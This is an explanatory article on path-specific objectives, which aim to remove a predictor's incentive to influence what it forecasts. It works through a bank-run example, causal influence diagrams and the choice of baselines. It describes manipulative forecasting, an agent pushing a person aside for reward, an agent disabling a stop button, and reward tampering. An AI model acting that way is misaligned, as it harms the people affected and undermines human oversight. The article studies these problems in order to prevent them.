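# Path-specific objectives: removing a predictor's incentive to influence what it predicts

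## Why would a predictor have an incentive to influence what it predicts?

A predictor outputs a forecast, and its objective is a score that compares the forecast with what then happens. Whenever people read the forecast and act on it, the forecast affects what happens, though people who build predictors usually assume it has no effect, as is true when the event is an eclipse. A predictor whose forecasts have this effect can score well either by describing the world accurately or by making the world easier to describe. A path-specific objective is a proposed way to remove the incentive to influence the world. It computes the score as if chosen variables, such as the readers' behaviour, had taken the values they would have had under some default output, so the predictor can't raise its score by influencing events through those variables.

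The problem is older than machine learning. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) calls a forecast correct if it matches the probabilities that hold after it is issued, and connects this idea with 1954 work by Simon and by Grunberg and Modigliani. It credits Merton with the idea of a self-fulfilling prophecy, a forecast that causes itself to be correct. Most of the theory of scoring forecasters developed on the assumption that forecasts don't affect what they predict. McCarthy (1956), whom the paper quotes, explicitly assumed that neither the forecaster nor the person paying for the forecast can influence the event. Researchers now call forecasts that break this assumption "performative".

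A scoring rule is *proper* if a forecaster who believes that an event has probability p maximizes their expected score by reporting p, and *strictly proper* if every other report has a lower expected score. Squared error is the standard example. The forecaster reports q and receives −(q − y)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The expected score is −p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q², which simplifies to −p + 2pq − q² and is highest at q = p. This result assumes that p stays fixed as q varies. If the report influences the event, p depends on q, and the expected score can be highest at a report that doesn't equal p.

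### A published forecast of a bank run

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, while readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Their curve for the readers' reaction is a cubic. A straight line with invented numbers is easier to follow. Say that the forecaster publishes a probability q, and that the run then has probability

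r(q) = 0.2 + 0.7q.

The 0.2 is the risk if readers do not react at all, and the 0.7 measures how strongly the forecast moves them. Putting r(q) in the place of p gives the expected score:

−r + 2rq − q² = −(0.2 + 0.7q) + 2q(0.2 + 0.7q) − q² = 0.4q² − 0.3q − 0.2.

Exactly one forecast is self-consistent, meaning that it is still accurate after publication. Solving q = 0.2 + 0.7q gives q = 2/3, with an expected score of −0.222. But the coefficient on q² in the expected score is positive, so the maximum is at either q = 0 or q = 1. It is at q = 1, where the expected score is −0.10. The predictor therefore scores best by announcing that a run is certain, even though the true probability of a run given that announcement is 0.9.

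Expected squared error is the sum of two losses, and separating them shows where the gain comes from. The first is (q − r)², the squared gap between the forecast and the true probability. The second is r(1 − r), the part of the outcome that nobody could have foreseen.

| Forecast q | Probability of a run, r(q) | Error, (q − r)² | Unpredictability, r(1 − r) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
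| 0 | 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.160 | −0.200 |
| 0.375 (the worst) | 0.4625 | 0.008 | 0.249 | −0.256 |
| 2/3 (self-consistent) | 2/3 | 0 | 0.222 | −0.222 |
| 1 (the best) | 0.9 | 0.010 | 0.090 | −0.100 |

Raising the forecast from 2/3 to 1 adds 0.01 in error but removes 0.132 in unpredictability. Even a forecast of no risk, which is wrong by 0.2, scores better than the accurate one. The score rewards near-certain outcomes, whether or not they are bank runs, and with these readers a near-certain run is the easiest such outcome to bring about.

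The same effect is milder when the forecast has less influence. If the slope is 0.3 instead of 0.7, the accurate forecast is 0.286, but the best-scoring forecast is 0.125, which makes the true probability 0.2375. The forecaster now plays the risk down, because calm readers make survival more certain.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this problem extends beyond squared error. For any strictly proper scoring rule, there are reactions, even ones that dampen the forecast's influence, whose only self-consistent forecast is not the best-scoring one. Under fairly mild conditions on how a random reaction curve arises, the best-scoring forecast is almost surely not self-consistent, unless it sits at the edge of the range. They also simulated 948 random linear reactions with five possible outcomes under the quadratic score. The best-scoring forecast lay on average 0.10 from the probabilities it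 produced, measured as the distance between the two lists of five probabilities. These are toy reactions, so the figure is of little use for judging real newspapers, but it suggests that the effect doesn't require specially constructed examples. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) likewise finds that strictly proper rules fail to deter manipulation in a model of yes-or-no forecasts.

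Changing the scoring rule can only partly solve the problem. For yes-or-no events with a known limit on how sharply readers react to the forecast, Oesterheld and colleagues construct proper scoring rules that make the best-scoring forecast as close to accurate as desired. These rules must penalize the same misreport far more in some parts of the probability scale than in others, and the disparity grows exponentially as the allowed error shrinks. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee this closeness. Even accurate forecasts don't remove the incentive to influence the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues' cubic bank example has three self-consistent forecasts, at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Squared error gives −0.09 to the outer two and −0.24 to the middle one, so a perfectly accurate forecaster would still have a reason to steer away from 0.6.

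Boeken and colleagues instead propose scoring the forecaster on an unbiased estimate of the distance between the forecast and the probabilities it induces. In the bank example, this score would include the error column of the table but not the unpredictability column, so the best forecast would be 2/3. But no function of a single yes-or-no outcome has r² as its expected value, so an unbiased estimate of (q − r)² requires at least two independent outcomes under the same forecast, and the bank example provides only one.

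Whether this influence is harmful depends on what the forecast causes. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death exceeds 70%. One type of patient dies 90% of the time without the extra care and 20% of the time with it. No forecast for these patients can be accurate, because a forecast of 90% leads to extra care, which lowers the risk to 20%, while a forecast of 20% leads to no extra care, which leaves the risk at 90%. The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70%, which means the patients don't get the extra care and die at the higher rate of 90%.

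### The forecaster as a causal diagram

The arithmetic revealed the incentive because it included the readers' reaction, which usually nobody can write down. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) showed how much one can learn about incentives from a diagram alone. One of its applications is a question-answering system whose forecast of a company's bankruptcy scares off investors and so comes true.

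A *causal influence diagram* is a directed graph without cycles in which the arrows stand for causal influence. It has decision nodes, which a decision-maker sets, utility nodes, which the decision-maker's objective adds up, and ordinary nodes for everything else. The diagram for the bank run is a chain with one shortcut:

evidence → forecast → readers' reaction → outcome → score, and also forecast → score.

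The forecast is the decision and the score is the utility. The arrow from evidence to forecast means that the forecaster sees the evidence before choosing. The shortcut is there because the score compares the outcome with the forecast itself. (The bank's own condition is missing from the drawing because the example holds it fixed, inside the 0.2.)

The drawing shows who influences whom but not how. A *structural causal model* adds that: it makes each variable a function of its parents in the graph and of its own independent noise. For the bank run, call the forecast Q, the readers' reaction W (for withdrawals), the outcome Y and the score U, and let N be a random number drawn evenly between 0 and 1. Then:

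- W = 0.7Q
- Y = 1 if N is at most 0.2 + W, and otherwise Y = 0
- U = −(Q − Y)²

No function determines Q until the forecaster adopts a *policy*, a rule for choosing a forecast based on the evidence. An optimal policy maximises the expected score.

An *intervention*, written do(Q = 1), replaces Q's function with the constant 1 and leaves the other functions unchanged. Another variable's *potential response* is the value it would take under an intervention, with the noise unchanged. The readers' potential response to a forecast of 1, written W(q = 1), is 0.7, and their potential response to a forecast of 0, written W(q = 0), is 0.

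The most important construction here is the *nested counterfactual*, a potential response in which one variable takes the value it would have had under a different intervention. Suppose the forecaster publishes q = 1 and the noise is N = 0.5. The noise is below the run threshold of 0.9, so the run happens and the score is a perfect 0. If the score still uses the forecast of 1 but the readers react as they would have to a forecast of 0, the threshold drops to 0.2, the bank survives, and the score is −1. This second score is the nested counterfactual U(W(q = 0)). Comparing the two scores isolates the forecast's effect on the score through the readers. No experiment could observe the second score directly, because the same readers cannot see two different forecasts on the same morning.

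### The instrumental control incentive

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, build their central definition out of this. Take a model with a single decision D and total utility U. There is an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable X, in a given decision context (what the decision-maker has observed), if under every optimal policy

E[U(X(d)) | context] ≠ E[U | context].

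Here d is an alternative decision. An earlier version, in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020), states explicitly that one such d is enough, in one context that has positive probability. In words, the condition is that the expected utility would change if the decision affected X as d would have, and affected everything else as it actually does. Control over X is then one of the means by which the optimal decision achieves its utility. Statisticians who divide causal effects into parts would recognise this change as an indirect effect of the decision on the utility through X.

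The bank run meets the definition. The only optimal policy is to publish q = 1, which has an expected score of −0.10. If the readers' reaction is instead set to W(q = 0), their reaction to a forecast of 0, the run has probability 0.2. The forecast being scored is still 1, so the expected score falls to −0.80. Publishing 1 therefore raises the expected score by 0.70 through its effect on readers.

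One can tell from the graph alone whether such an incentive is possible. Everitt and colleagues prove that a graph with one decision *admits* an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node.

If no directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node, there is no incentive to influence X, because either no directed path leads from the decision to X or none leads from X to a utility node.

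1. If the decision cannot reach X, then X(d) equals X whatever the noise, so putting X(d) into the model changes nothing.
2. If X cannot reach any utility node, then X(d) may well differ from X, but the utility comes out the same for every value of X.

Either way, U(X(d)) equals U for every setting of the noise, so the two expectations are equal under every policy, optimal or not. To prove the converse, Everitt and colleagues take any graph that has the path and construct functions for it under which the incentive appears.

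A graph "admits" an incentive if the incentive is present in at least one model with that graph, though not necessarily in all of them. For example, if the bank's depositors never read the newspaper, W is 0 whatever Q is, so there is no incentive even though the graph still has an arrow from forecast to reaction. The graph also doesn't show how strong an effect is, so slopes of 0.7 and 0.007 give the same graph. If the graph is correct, a missing path rules out an incentive to influence that variable, while a path that is present is only a reason to investigate further.

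For the bank forecaster, the readers' reaction and the outcome both lie on a path from forecast to score, so the graph admits an instrumental control incentive on each. (It trivially admits one on the score itself.) The graph admits none on the evidence, because no arrow leads from the forecast back to it. It also admits none on a variable that the forecast changes but that doesn't affect the score, however much damage the change does.

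This incentive is easy to confuse with an older concept, *value of control*. A variable has positive value of control if the decision-maker could achieve higher expected utility by choosing that variable's function as well as its own policy. The 2019 paper called this an "intervention incentive". Carey and colleagues object that it includes things the decision-maker cannot bring about. Under this definition, a chess program would always have an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately.

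We can add the bank's solvency last month to its diagram, with arrows to the evidence and to the outcome. If the forecaster could set that solvency so high that the 0.2 fell to 0, it could publish a forecast of 0, there would be no run, and its expected score would rise from −0.10 to a perfect 0. Solvency therefore has positive value of control. But a forecast published today cannot change last month's accounts, so the forecaster has no instrumental control incentive on solvency. Value of control requires only a path from the variable to the utility (after deleting arrows from observations that don't help the decision). The newer criterion, instrumental control incentive, also requires a path from the decision to the variable. This makes it the better guide for a designer who wants to know what a predictor might do with its forecasts.

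### When training rewards influence

The argument so far concerns optimal policies. A trained predictor's behaviour depends on its training, and much ordinary training does not reward influence. When a model learns from a fixed archive of past bank failures, its outputs cannot change the recorded outcomes, so it does best by matching them. Language models learn from existing text in the same way. The loss they minimise at that stage is the negative of the logarithmic scoring rule, as Oesterheld and colleagues note.

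More surprisingly, the reward for influence can be missing even when the forecasts do change the outcomes. It depends on which slope the training follows. Suppose that the bank forecaster publishes, waits for the outcome, and then adjusts its forecast to have fitted that outcome better. Each adjustment treats the outcome as given, so the slope it follows is on average 2(r − q), which is zero at the self-consistent forecast. Retraining fully on the results of each forecast ends up in the same place: starting from 0.2, the forecasts run 0.34, 0.438, 0.507 and onwards to 2/3. The run is then far likelier than the 0.2 it would have been with indifferent readers, but this is influence that nothing in the training rewarded. (Such procedures need not settle down. In the intensive care example the forecast would swing back and forth across the 70% line.)

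A method that follows the slope of the whole expected score includes an extra term, 0.7(2q − 1), which comes from the forecast's effect on the run. At q = 2/3 that term is +0.233, which pushes the forecast towards 1. Such training ends at q = 1 if it starts above 0.375 and at q = 0 if it starts below. Oesterheld and colleagues identify methods that behave this way, including policy-gradient methods, which try out outputs and reinforce those that scored well, when they are applied to the realised score. A method that learns the average score of each possible forecast by trying forecasts at random, and then picks the highest, also arrives at q = 1.

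Selection between models can reward influence on the outcome even when the training of each individual model does not. In population-based training, many models learn in parallel, and the procedure periodically replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of models from the best-scoring fifth. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) points out that this outer loop can select directly for parameters that shift the data. In the bank example, if each forecaster had its own bank and its own readers, any forecasters that drifted towards 1 would replace those that predicted 2/3, even if training only fitted each forecaster to its own outcomes. A company that keeps whichever of its forecasting products has the best track record applies a similar selection pressure.

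Hudson lists other ways a predictor could come to exploit its influence even if nobody designed the training to reward this. The model may itself search for the forecast with the highest expected score. It may have trained only on historical data and then generalise badly to a setting where its forecasts affect outcomes. Or developers may build it by some process other than gradient updates. The experimental evidence is thin. In a toy world with eight actions and eight outcomes, Hudson trained models to forecast the outcome of each action for a simulated decision-maker, and let the training signal pass through the forecasts' effect on the decision. Accuracy on the chosen actions rose, accuracy across all the actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's utility levelled off early. So a model will learn to steer decisions when training rewards it for doing so, but the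 experiment built in that reward deliberately and doesn't show how often it would arise unplanned.

Generalisation is the hardest route to rule out by inspecting the training. On an archive of old bank failures, "report the probability you believe" and "report whatever maximises the expected score" produce the same forecasts, so a perfect record there is no evidence of which one the model has learned. They produce different forecasts only once the newspaper prints the forecast, because printing it can affect whether the bank fails.

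## How is an objective written so that influence along a chosen path earns nothing?

In the bank run's nested counterfactual, the score uses one forecast while the readers react to another. To extend this to any graph, a path-specific objective needs only a general rule for which functions receive the real output and which receive a reference output. That rule comes from statistics, where researchers wanted to know how much of a treatment's effect travels along a particular path.

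### Effects along selected arrows

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) defines the effect of X on Y along a chosen set of arrows. The definition uses a default value x̄ for X, a new value x, and a subgraph with the same nodes but only some of the original arrows. X changes from x̄ to x, but the change travels only along the subgraph's arrows. Every function in the model keeps all its inputs. Inputs that arrive along the subgraph's arrows take their new values, while all other inputs take the values they would have had under do(X = x̄), with the noise unchanged. The *path-specific effect* is the value of Y in this altered model when X = x, minus its value when X = x̄.

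Pearl's illustration has two intermediate variables, which we can call B and C. Leaving out the noise and inventing some simple functions, let

- B = X
- C = B + 2X
- Y = B × C

and let X go from a default of 1 to a new value of 2. Under the default, B = 1, C = 3 and Y = 3. If the new value travels everywhere, B = 2, C = 6 and Y = 12, so the total effect is 9. Now select only the path X → B → C → Y. B takes its new value of 2 and passes it to C, but C still receives the default X of 1 along the direct arrow, so C = 2 + 2 = 4. Y receives the new C but the default B, so Y = 1 × 4 = 4. The effect along this path is 1.

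B has two values at once in this calculation, 2 in the function for C and 1 in the function for Y. Holding B constant would not isolate the path, because B has to change for the path to carry any influence. Pearl therefore describes the operation as deactivating paths instead of fixing variables. Because B takes two values at once, data alone generally can't reveal this kind of effect, as *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) explains.

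The default values also differ from constants that an analyst picks. Pearl considers a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a certain drug, and for whom the drug works only alongside aspirin. The drug has no effect if we hold aspirin at the level this patient would take without the drug, which is none, but it works if we hold aspirin at some prescribed dose. Pearl calls the effect at the patient's own untreated level the *natural direct effect*, and path-specific effects extend this idea to arbitrary sets of arrows. One of his applications is close to forecasting. A firm deciding whether to conceal a decision from a competitor needs to know the decision's natural direct effect, which is what it would achieve without the competitor's reaction. A newspaper that computes a forecast but doesn't publish it makes the same kind of comparison possible.

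### From an effect to an objective

Pearl wanted to measure effects. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, give a system such an effect to maximise. Their *path-specific objective* for an action a is

(total utility when a acts only along the arrows of G′) − (total utility under ā),

with the same noise in both terms. The system chooses the action for which the expected value of this difference is highest. The definition has three ingredients that a designer must supply.

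- **G′** is the subgraph, the set of arrows along which an action can earn credit. If G′ contains every arrow, the path-specific effect is the total effect, and the objective is just the ordinary one minus a constant.
- **ā** is the default action. It determines the values that travel along the cut arrows. For a predictor it is a default output, such as a withheld forecast, and choosing it well is a design problem in its own right.
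- **π** is a policy for later actions. A system that acts repeatedly will act again after a, and the utility of a depends on what it does then. Farquhar and colleagues fill in the policy that the system currently expects its future self to follow. This leaves one open decision, so the definition of an instrumental control incentive, which assumes a single decision, can apply.

It matters that ā doesn't change with the system's own choice. An earlier proposal, *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (Taylor, 2016), formalised an idea of Chris Olah's without such a fixed reference. There the ignored variable takes whatever distribution the system's own behaviour gives it. In Taylor's example, an AI that makes paperclips has a shutdown button and is meant to ignore its own effect on the button. If nobody presses the button, making ten paperclips is worth 10 and shutting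 down is worth 0. If somebody presses it, the values swap. But making ten paperclips causes people to press the button, and shutting down leaves it unpressed, so whichever action the AI settles on, the other looks better. The only stable solution is to randomise between the two, with equal probability given these payoffs. Under a fixed default, the button's state in the calculation doesn't depend on the choice, so finding the best action is an ordinary maximisation.

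### The bank run with one arrow cut

In the bank example, the path to remove is forecast → readers' reaction → outcome → score. Cutting the first arrow is enough. The direct arrow from the forecast to the score stays, because a forecast that earned no credit for matching the outcome would be useless.

Take "forecast withheld" as the default output. Readers who see no forecast still hear rumours, so say that W(withheld) = 0.1, which gives the run a probability of 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. Following Pearl's recipe, the function for W now receives the default output instead of the real one, so W is 0.1 whatever the newspaper publishes. The other functions stay as they were, and the forecast now affects nothing but the score. The expected score of publishing q is

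−0.3(1 − q)² − 0.7q² = −q² + 0.6q − 0.3.

Its slope is −2q + 0.6, so the best forecast is q = 0.3. (Strictly, the objective also subtracts the score under the default. A withheld forecast has no squared error, so the designer has to assign it some number, but as that number is the same for every q it doesn't move the maximum.)

The same expression can be written as −(q − 0.3)² − 0.21, where 0.21 is the variance of the outcome, 0.3 × 0.7. The uncut predictor could reduce this variance by frightening readers. Here no forecast can change it, so the predictor has no incentive to influence readers and can raise its score only by moving q closer to 0.3. Any strictly proper scoring rule would also make 0.3 the best report, because the probability no longer depends on the report.

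| Published forecast q | True probability of a run | Expected score, uncut | Expected score, cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | −0.200 | −0.300 |
| 0.3 (best under the cut) | 0.41 | −0.254 | −0.210 |
| 2/3 (self-consistent) | 0.67 | −0.222 | −0.344 |
| 1 (best without the cut) | 0.90 | −0.100 | −0.700 |

The newspaper then prints the forecast of 0.3, and real readers react to it. Their withdrawals are W = 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and the true probability of a run is 0.41. The forecast would have been accurate if nobody had published it, but publishing it made a run more likely, so the forecast is 0.11 too low. The predictor still influences the readers, even though it no longer has any incentive to.

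The influence no longer affects which forecast the predictor chooses. If the readers' slope were 0.9 instead of 0.7, with the probability under silence still at 0.3, the predictor would still publish 0.3, and the run would have a probability of 0.47. With a slope of 0.1, it would again publish 0.3, and the run would have a probability of 0.23. The uncut predictor, in contrast, tailored its forecast to the readers' reaction.

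The cut score can also differ from the score that the actual outcome would give. If the noise is N = 0.35 and the newspaper publishes 0.3, depositors run, because 0.35 is below the threshold of 0.41. Under the default, the threshold would have been 0.3 and the bank would have survived. The predictor therefore receives −0.09, the score for forecasting 0.3 when no run happens, even though depositors did run. To compute this score, somebody has to work out or estimate what the readers would have done under the default.

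Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, write the construction as an algorithm with three steps:

1. Remove the chosen arrows from the graph.
2. Give each variable that has lost a parent a "natural" distribution, and give the other decision-makers fixed policies.
3. Train the system in the resulting model.

One application is a game in which a defender, strong with probability 0.9, either defends or retreats, and an opponent sees the action and decides whether to attack. The defender gets 2 for not being attacked and 1 for the action that suits its type, which is retreating if it is weak. The opponent attacks only those who retreat, so a weak defender does best by bluffing: defending earns 2, and retreating earns 1. The training model removes the arrow from the defender's action to the opponent's decision. Bluffing then has no effect on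 the attack, while retreating still adds 1, so a weak defender learns to retreat. In the real game it gets attacked and earns 1 instead of 2. The bank predictor also scores lower in its real setting, with −0.254 instead of −0.100.

Another game shows that a player can learn only if some path still connects its action to its payoff. One player sees a number and sends a signal, and a second player sees the signal and bets on the number. The signaller's payoff depends on its signal only through the bet, so removing the arrow from signal to bet makes every signal equally good and the signaller learns nothing. The bank forecaster can still learn because its forecast also affects the score directly.

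### Several steps, with part of the state delicate

A newspaper that forecasts every day can influence tomorrow's readers as well as today's. Farquhar and colleagues model such cases as a decision process that runs in steps. At each step t, the system observes the state and takes an action, and the two together determine the reward and the next state. The state has two parts. Z, the delicate part, is hard to specify a reward for and easily harmed by deliberate influence. S is the rest, which they call robust. Each part can affect the other from one step to the next. The designer must judge what belongs in Z.

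Leaving Z out of the reward removes the incentive to influence Z only if Z has no route to the reward at all. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the incentive remains whenever Z can affect S and S affects the reward. In the bank example, the readers' reaction doesn't appear in the score, yet the uncut predictor gained by influencing it.

Cutting the arrow from the action to Z isn't enough either. Suppose the newspaper publishes its forecast for our bank on Monday, and a forecast of 0.5 or more leads the bank to cap withdrawals that evening. The cap is part of S. Depositors at a second bank hear of the cap and become nervous, which raises the probability of a run on the second bank on Tuesday from 0.3 to 0.9. Their nervousness is part of Z. On Tuesday the predictor makes an unpublished forecast for the second bank, reporting the probability of a run given how nervous the depositors are.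 Its expected score that day is −0.21 if they are calm and −0.09 if they are nervous.

If the designer cuts only the arrows from forecasts to nervousness, publishing 0.3 on Monday gives a two-day score of −0.21 − 0.21 = −0.42. Publishing 0.5 lowers Monday's score by 0.04 but triggers the cap, for a total of −0.25 − 0.09 = −0.34. The predictor publishes 0.5 because this will frighten people. If the designer also cuts the arrow from the cap to nervousness, the depositors in the calculation stay as calm as they would have been without Monday's forecast. Publishing 0.5 then gives −0.25 − 0.21 = −0.46, so 0.3 is best again.

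For this reason Farquhar and colleagues remove two families of arrows, from the present step onwards: every arrow from an action to the next step's Z, and every arrow from S to the next step's Z. The arrows from Z to later Z stay, as do the arrows from Z to S and to the reward. Their Proposition 1 states two things about the resulting graph. It admits no instrumental control incentive on Z. And the path-specific objective equals, up to a constant,

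the total reward under a and π, with every later Z set to the value it would have had under ā.

Under the graphical criterion, an instrumental control incentive on Z requires a directed path from the decision through Z to the utility. After the cuts, each later Z has only one arrow from the previous step's state or action, and it comes from the previous Z. These arrows trace back to the present Z, which was settled before the system acted. No directed path leads from the action to any later Z, so the system can have no instrumental control incentive on a later Z.

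The formula follows from applying Pearl's definition one step at a time. The next Z no longer has arrows from the action or from S, so these inputs take their default values. Its only other input, the present Z, doesn't depend on what the system does now. The next Z is therefore what it would have been under ā. The same is true of every later Z, because the previous Z, S and the action all enter it with the values they would have had under ā. Every other variable keeps its ordinary function and takes these default values of Z wherever Z is an input. Adding up the rewards gives the total reward under a with Z held to its default course. The objective then subtracts the total reward under ā, which is a constant because it is the same for every a.

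In practice, a designer can therefore calculate the total reward as usual, with one substitution. The result also holds when the system can't observe all of Z, as long as the cuts also block the paths into the hidden part. In that case, the system can't compute the objective from what it observes, but a designer who knows the hidden part can.

The proposition covers only Z, so incentives to influence S remain. If the cap on withdrawals affected the second bank by another route, such as cash moving between the banks, the predictor could still gain by provoking a cap. The designer deliberately allows this, because S is the part of the world the system is meant to be free to use.

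A small example from Farquhar and colleagues shows how the steps fit together. A system tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round gives a reward of 1. The short way gives 10, but a person is standing on the path, and while they are there the short way achieves nothing. The system can also push the person into the river. Left to maximise its ordinary reward, it pushes the person in and then takes the short way, for a total of 10. Now treat the person's position as Z, and compute the reward as if they stayed where they are. Pushing opens nothing in this calculation, so the system can get no more than 1, and it takes the long way. (If delay costs nothing, pushing the person in and then going the long way round also totals 1. The cut removes the credit for pushing without adding a penalty, so any small cost of delay decides the matter.)

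If the person falls into the river for some unrelated reason, the system takes the short way, because it still observes the real Z and starts each new calculation from the real present, in which the path is now clear. A bank forecaster would behave the same way. If Monday's forecast made depositors nervous as a side effect, the forecaster would take their nervousness as the starting point for Tuesday's forecast, even though it had nothing to gain on Monday from causing it.

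### Which graph shows the incentive?

The same predictor now has two graphs. The real graph contains the path from forecast through readers to score, so by the graphical criterion the predictor may have an incentive to control the readers' reaction. The modified graph lacks that path. Farquhar and colleagues argue that the modified graph is the right one to consult. An instrumental control incentive is a property of optimal policies, and a policy is optimal only relative to some objective. Maximising the path-specific objective in the real model is the same as maximising ordinary utility in the modified model, so the modified model is the one for which the trained system is optimal.

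In the real model of the bank run, if the forecast stays at 0.3 but readers react as they would to a forecast of 1, the probability of a run rises from 0.41 to 0.9 and the expected real score falls from −0.254 to −0.45. The readers' behaviour therefore still affects the real score. But the best forecast for the real score is 1, so this difference doesn't explain why the predictor chose 0.3. In the modified model, the readers' reaction is 0.1 whatever the forecast, so the same replacement changes nothing and the expected score stays at −0.21.

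Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, makes this distinction by describing an agent with two diagrams, one of a "planning world", where it works out the best action, and one of a "learning world", the real one, where it carries that action out. One of his designs has a stop button that works in the real world but has no effect on the agent in the planning world, so the plan contains no direct reason to protect the agent from the button. Holtman considers the objection that a sufficiently intelligent agent would realise that the button stands between it and its reward, and would disable it. He replies that this treats the two agents as one. Only the planning-world agent has the reward function, and the button doesn't stop that agent. By the same reasoning, a more capable bank forecaster wouldn't find that it could raise its score by frightening readers, because the score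 it maximises gives no credit for doing so.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves that, under its definition of intention, an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a directed path runs from the agent's decision through that outcome to its utility. The modified graph has no such path through Z, which supports Farquhar and colleagues' description of their system as one that doesn't intend to influence Z. The system may still influence Z systematically, as the forecast of 0.3 does every time the newspaper prints it.

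Holtman's reply and the result on intention both depend on the system being optimal, or close to it, for the modified model. The graph describes the objective the designer wrote down. If a predictor trained on cut scores learned to pursue the real score instead, the real graph would apply and the predictor would still have the old incentive.

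## What value should stand in for the influenced variable?

The cut predictor published 0.3 because depositors who saw no forecast would add 0.1 to the risk of a run. If those depositors would add 0.4 instead, it would publish 0.6. In either case it has no incentive to influence readers, since the added risk doesn't depend on what it publishes. A poor baseline can therefore make the forecast useless, but it doesn't bring the incentive back if it meets the two conditions explained below.

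### Three ways to choose a baseline

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three baselines. Here sₜ and zₜ are the present values of the robust and delicate parts of the world, Zₜ₊ₙ is the delicate part n steps from now, and z̄ is the value that replaces it. The symbol ~ means that z̄ is drawn at random from the distribution on the right.

- Policy baseline: z̄ ~ p(Zₜ₊ₙ | sₜ, zₜ; π̄), the distribution Z would have if a trusted default policy π̄ chose every action from now on.
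- State baseline: z̄ ~ p̂(Zₜ₊ₙ | sₜ, zₜ), where p̂ is the designer's own rule for how Z evolves by itself.
- Fixed state: z̄ = zₜ, the present value, or a value recorded at the start.

Farquhar and colleagues consider the policy baseline the most principled. It is also the most demanding, because the designer has to work out what would happen under a policy that isn't in use, which usually requires a simulator of the whole system. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which describes a test environment for side effects, adds that in a random or chaotic world, doing nothing can lead to many different states. One simulated run is then not enough, and computing the whole distribution takes a lot of computation.

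The default policy must also have consequences that make sense to plan for, and doing nothing sometimes doesn't. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give the example of a system driving a car on a highway, where doing nothing would probably cause a crash. They are discussing penalties on a system's impact, but a path-specific objective would have the same problem. If the delicate variable were the passengers' state of mind, the system would plan its route as if the passengers had just been in an accident.

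The state baseline requires less from the designer, who needs a rule only for the delicate variable. For example, the rule might be that depositors' nervousness grows by a tenth for each day a rumour lasts. The rule is misleading when it omits a relevant factor, such as the failure of a nearby bank.

A fixed value requires only a record of the variable, but it is misleading when the variable would have changed anyway. Suppose that nervousness adds 0.04 to the risk of a run this morning and would add 0.1 by closing time if the newspaper printed no forecast. A predictor that uses the morning's value as its baseline publishes 0.24, which understates even what the risk would be without a forecast.

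*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compares a fixed value with a policy baseline in a small grid world where an agent moves objects to a goal area. The delicate variable is the agent's own reward function, which wrongly rewards rocks until a user corrects it to diamonds if the agent passes by. The fixed-value agent judges the future by its present reward function, so it may move rocks to the goal for a while and later have to clear them out. The policy-baseline agent uses the reward function it would have had after walking to the user and staying there, so it pursues diamonds from the start. Doing nothing would be a bad default policy here because the agent would never meet the user. The policy-baseline agent may also ignore a real correction if the user would not have made it under the default policy.

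Using a fixed value can do lasting damage when the delicate variable is a person's preferences and the objective also uses those preferences to judge the system. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, call this damage "lock-in". In one of their examples, a therapy chatbot is trained on the present preferences of a user, Charlie. If he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot may encourage them, even if he would later have come to question them. Judging each moment by the preferences he would have had without the chatbot avoids this problem, and Carroll and colleagues class Farquhar and colleagues' proposal with that approach. But the approach gives up on helping Charlie reach better preferences than he would have reached alone, which is much of what a therapy chatbot is for.

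### Two conditions on the baseline

Farquhar and colleagues require that z̄ not depend on the current output or on anything downstream of it, because such a dependence would restore the incentive they want to remove. A choice that looks reasonable can introduce this dependence. Suppose the newspaper forecasts a run on one bank on Monday and on a similar bank on Tuesday, and readers react to both forecasts along the same line as before. The designer sets Monday's baseline to silence and Tuesday's to "whatever we published on Monday", which looks like a fixed, known number by Tuesday.

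If Monday's forecast is q, the run in Tuesday's calculation has probability r = 0.2 + 0.7q. The predictor will forecast exactly r on Tuesday, for an expected score of −r(1 − r). Its total over the two days is

−(q − 0.3)² − 0.21 − r(1 − r).

This value is highest, at −0.444, when q is about 0.18. The forecast of 0.3 gives −0.452. The predictor therefore understates Monday's risk so that the readers in Tuesday's calculation are calmer and more predictable. The gain is small, but it again gives the predictor an incentive to influence readers.

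The baseline must also not depend on the policy being trained, because the standard convergence results for the learning algorithm assume that the rules of the environment stay fixed while the learner improves. If z̄ follows the learner's own policy, every improvement changes the score of every action. The algorithm may still converge, but the standard results no longer guarantee it.

The most direct way to break both conditions is to set z̄ to the value that Z really takes, given the actual output and the actual policy. The path-specific objective then becomes the ordinary objective. In the bank example, this means replacing W = 0.1 in the cut calculation with W = 0.7q. The cut score −q² + 0.6q − 0.3 then turns back into 0.4q² − 0.3q − 0.2, and the best forecast is again 1.

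### Which default for a forecast?

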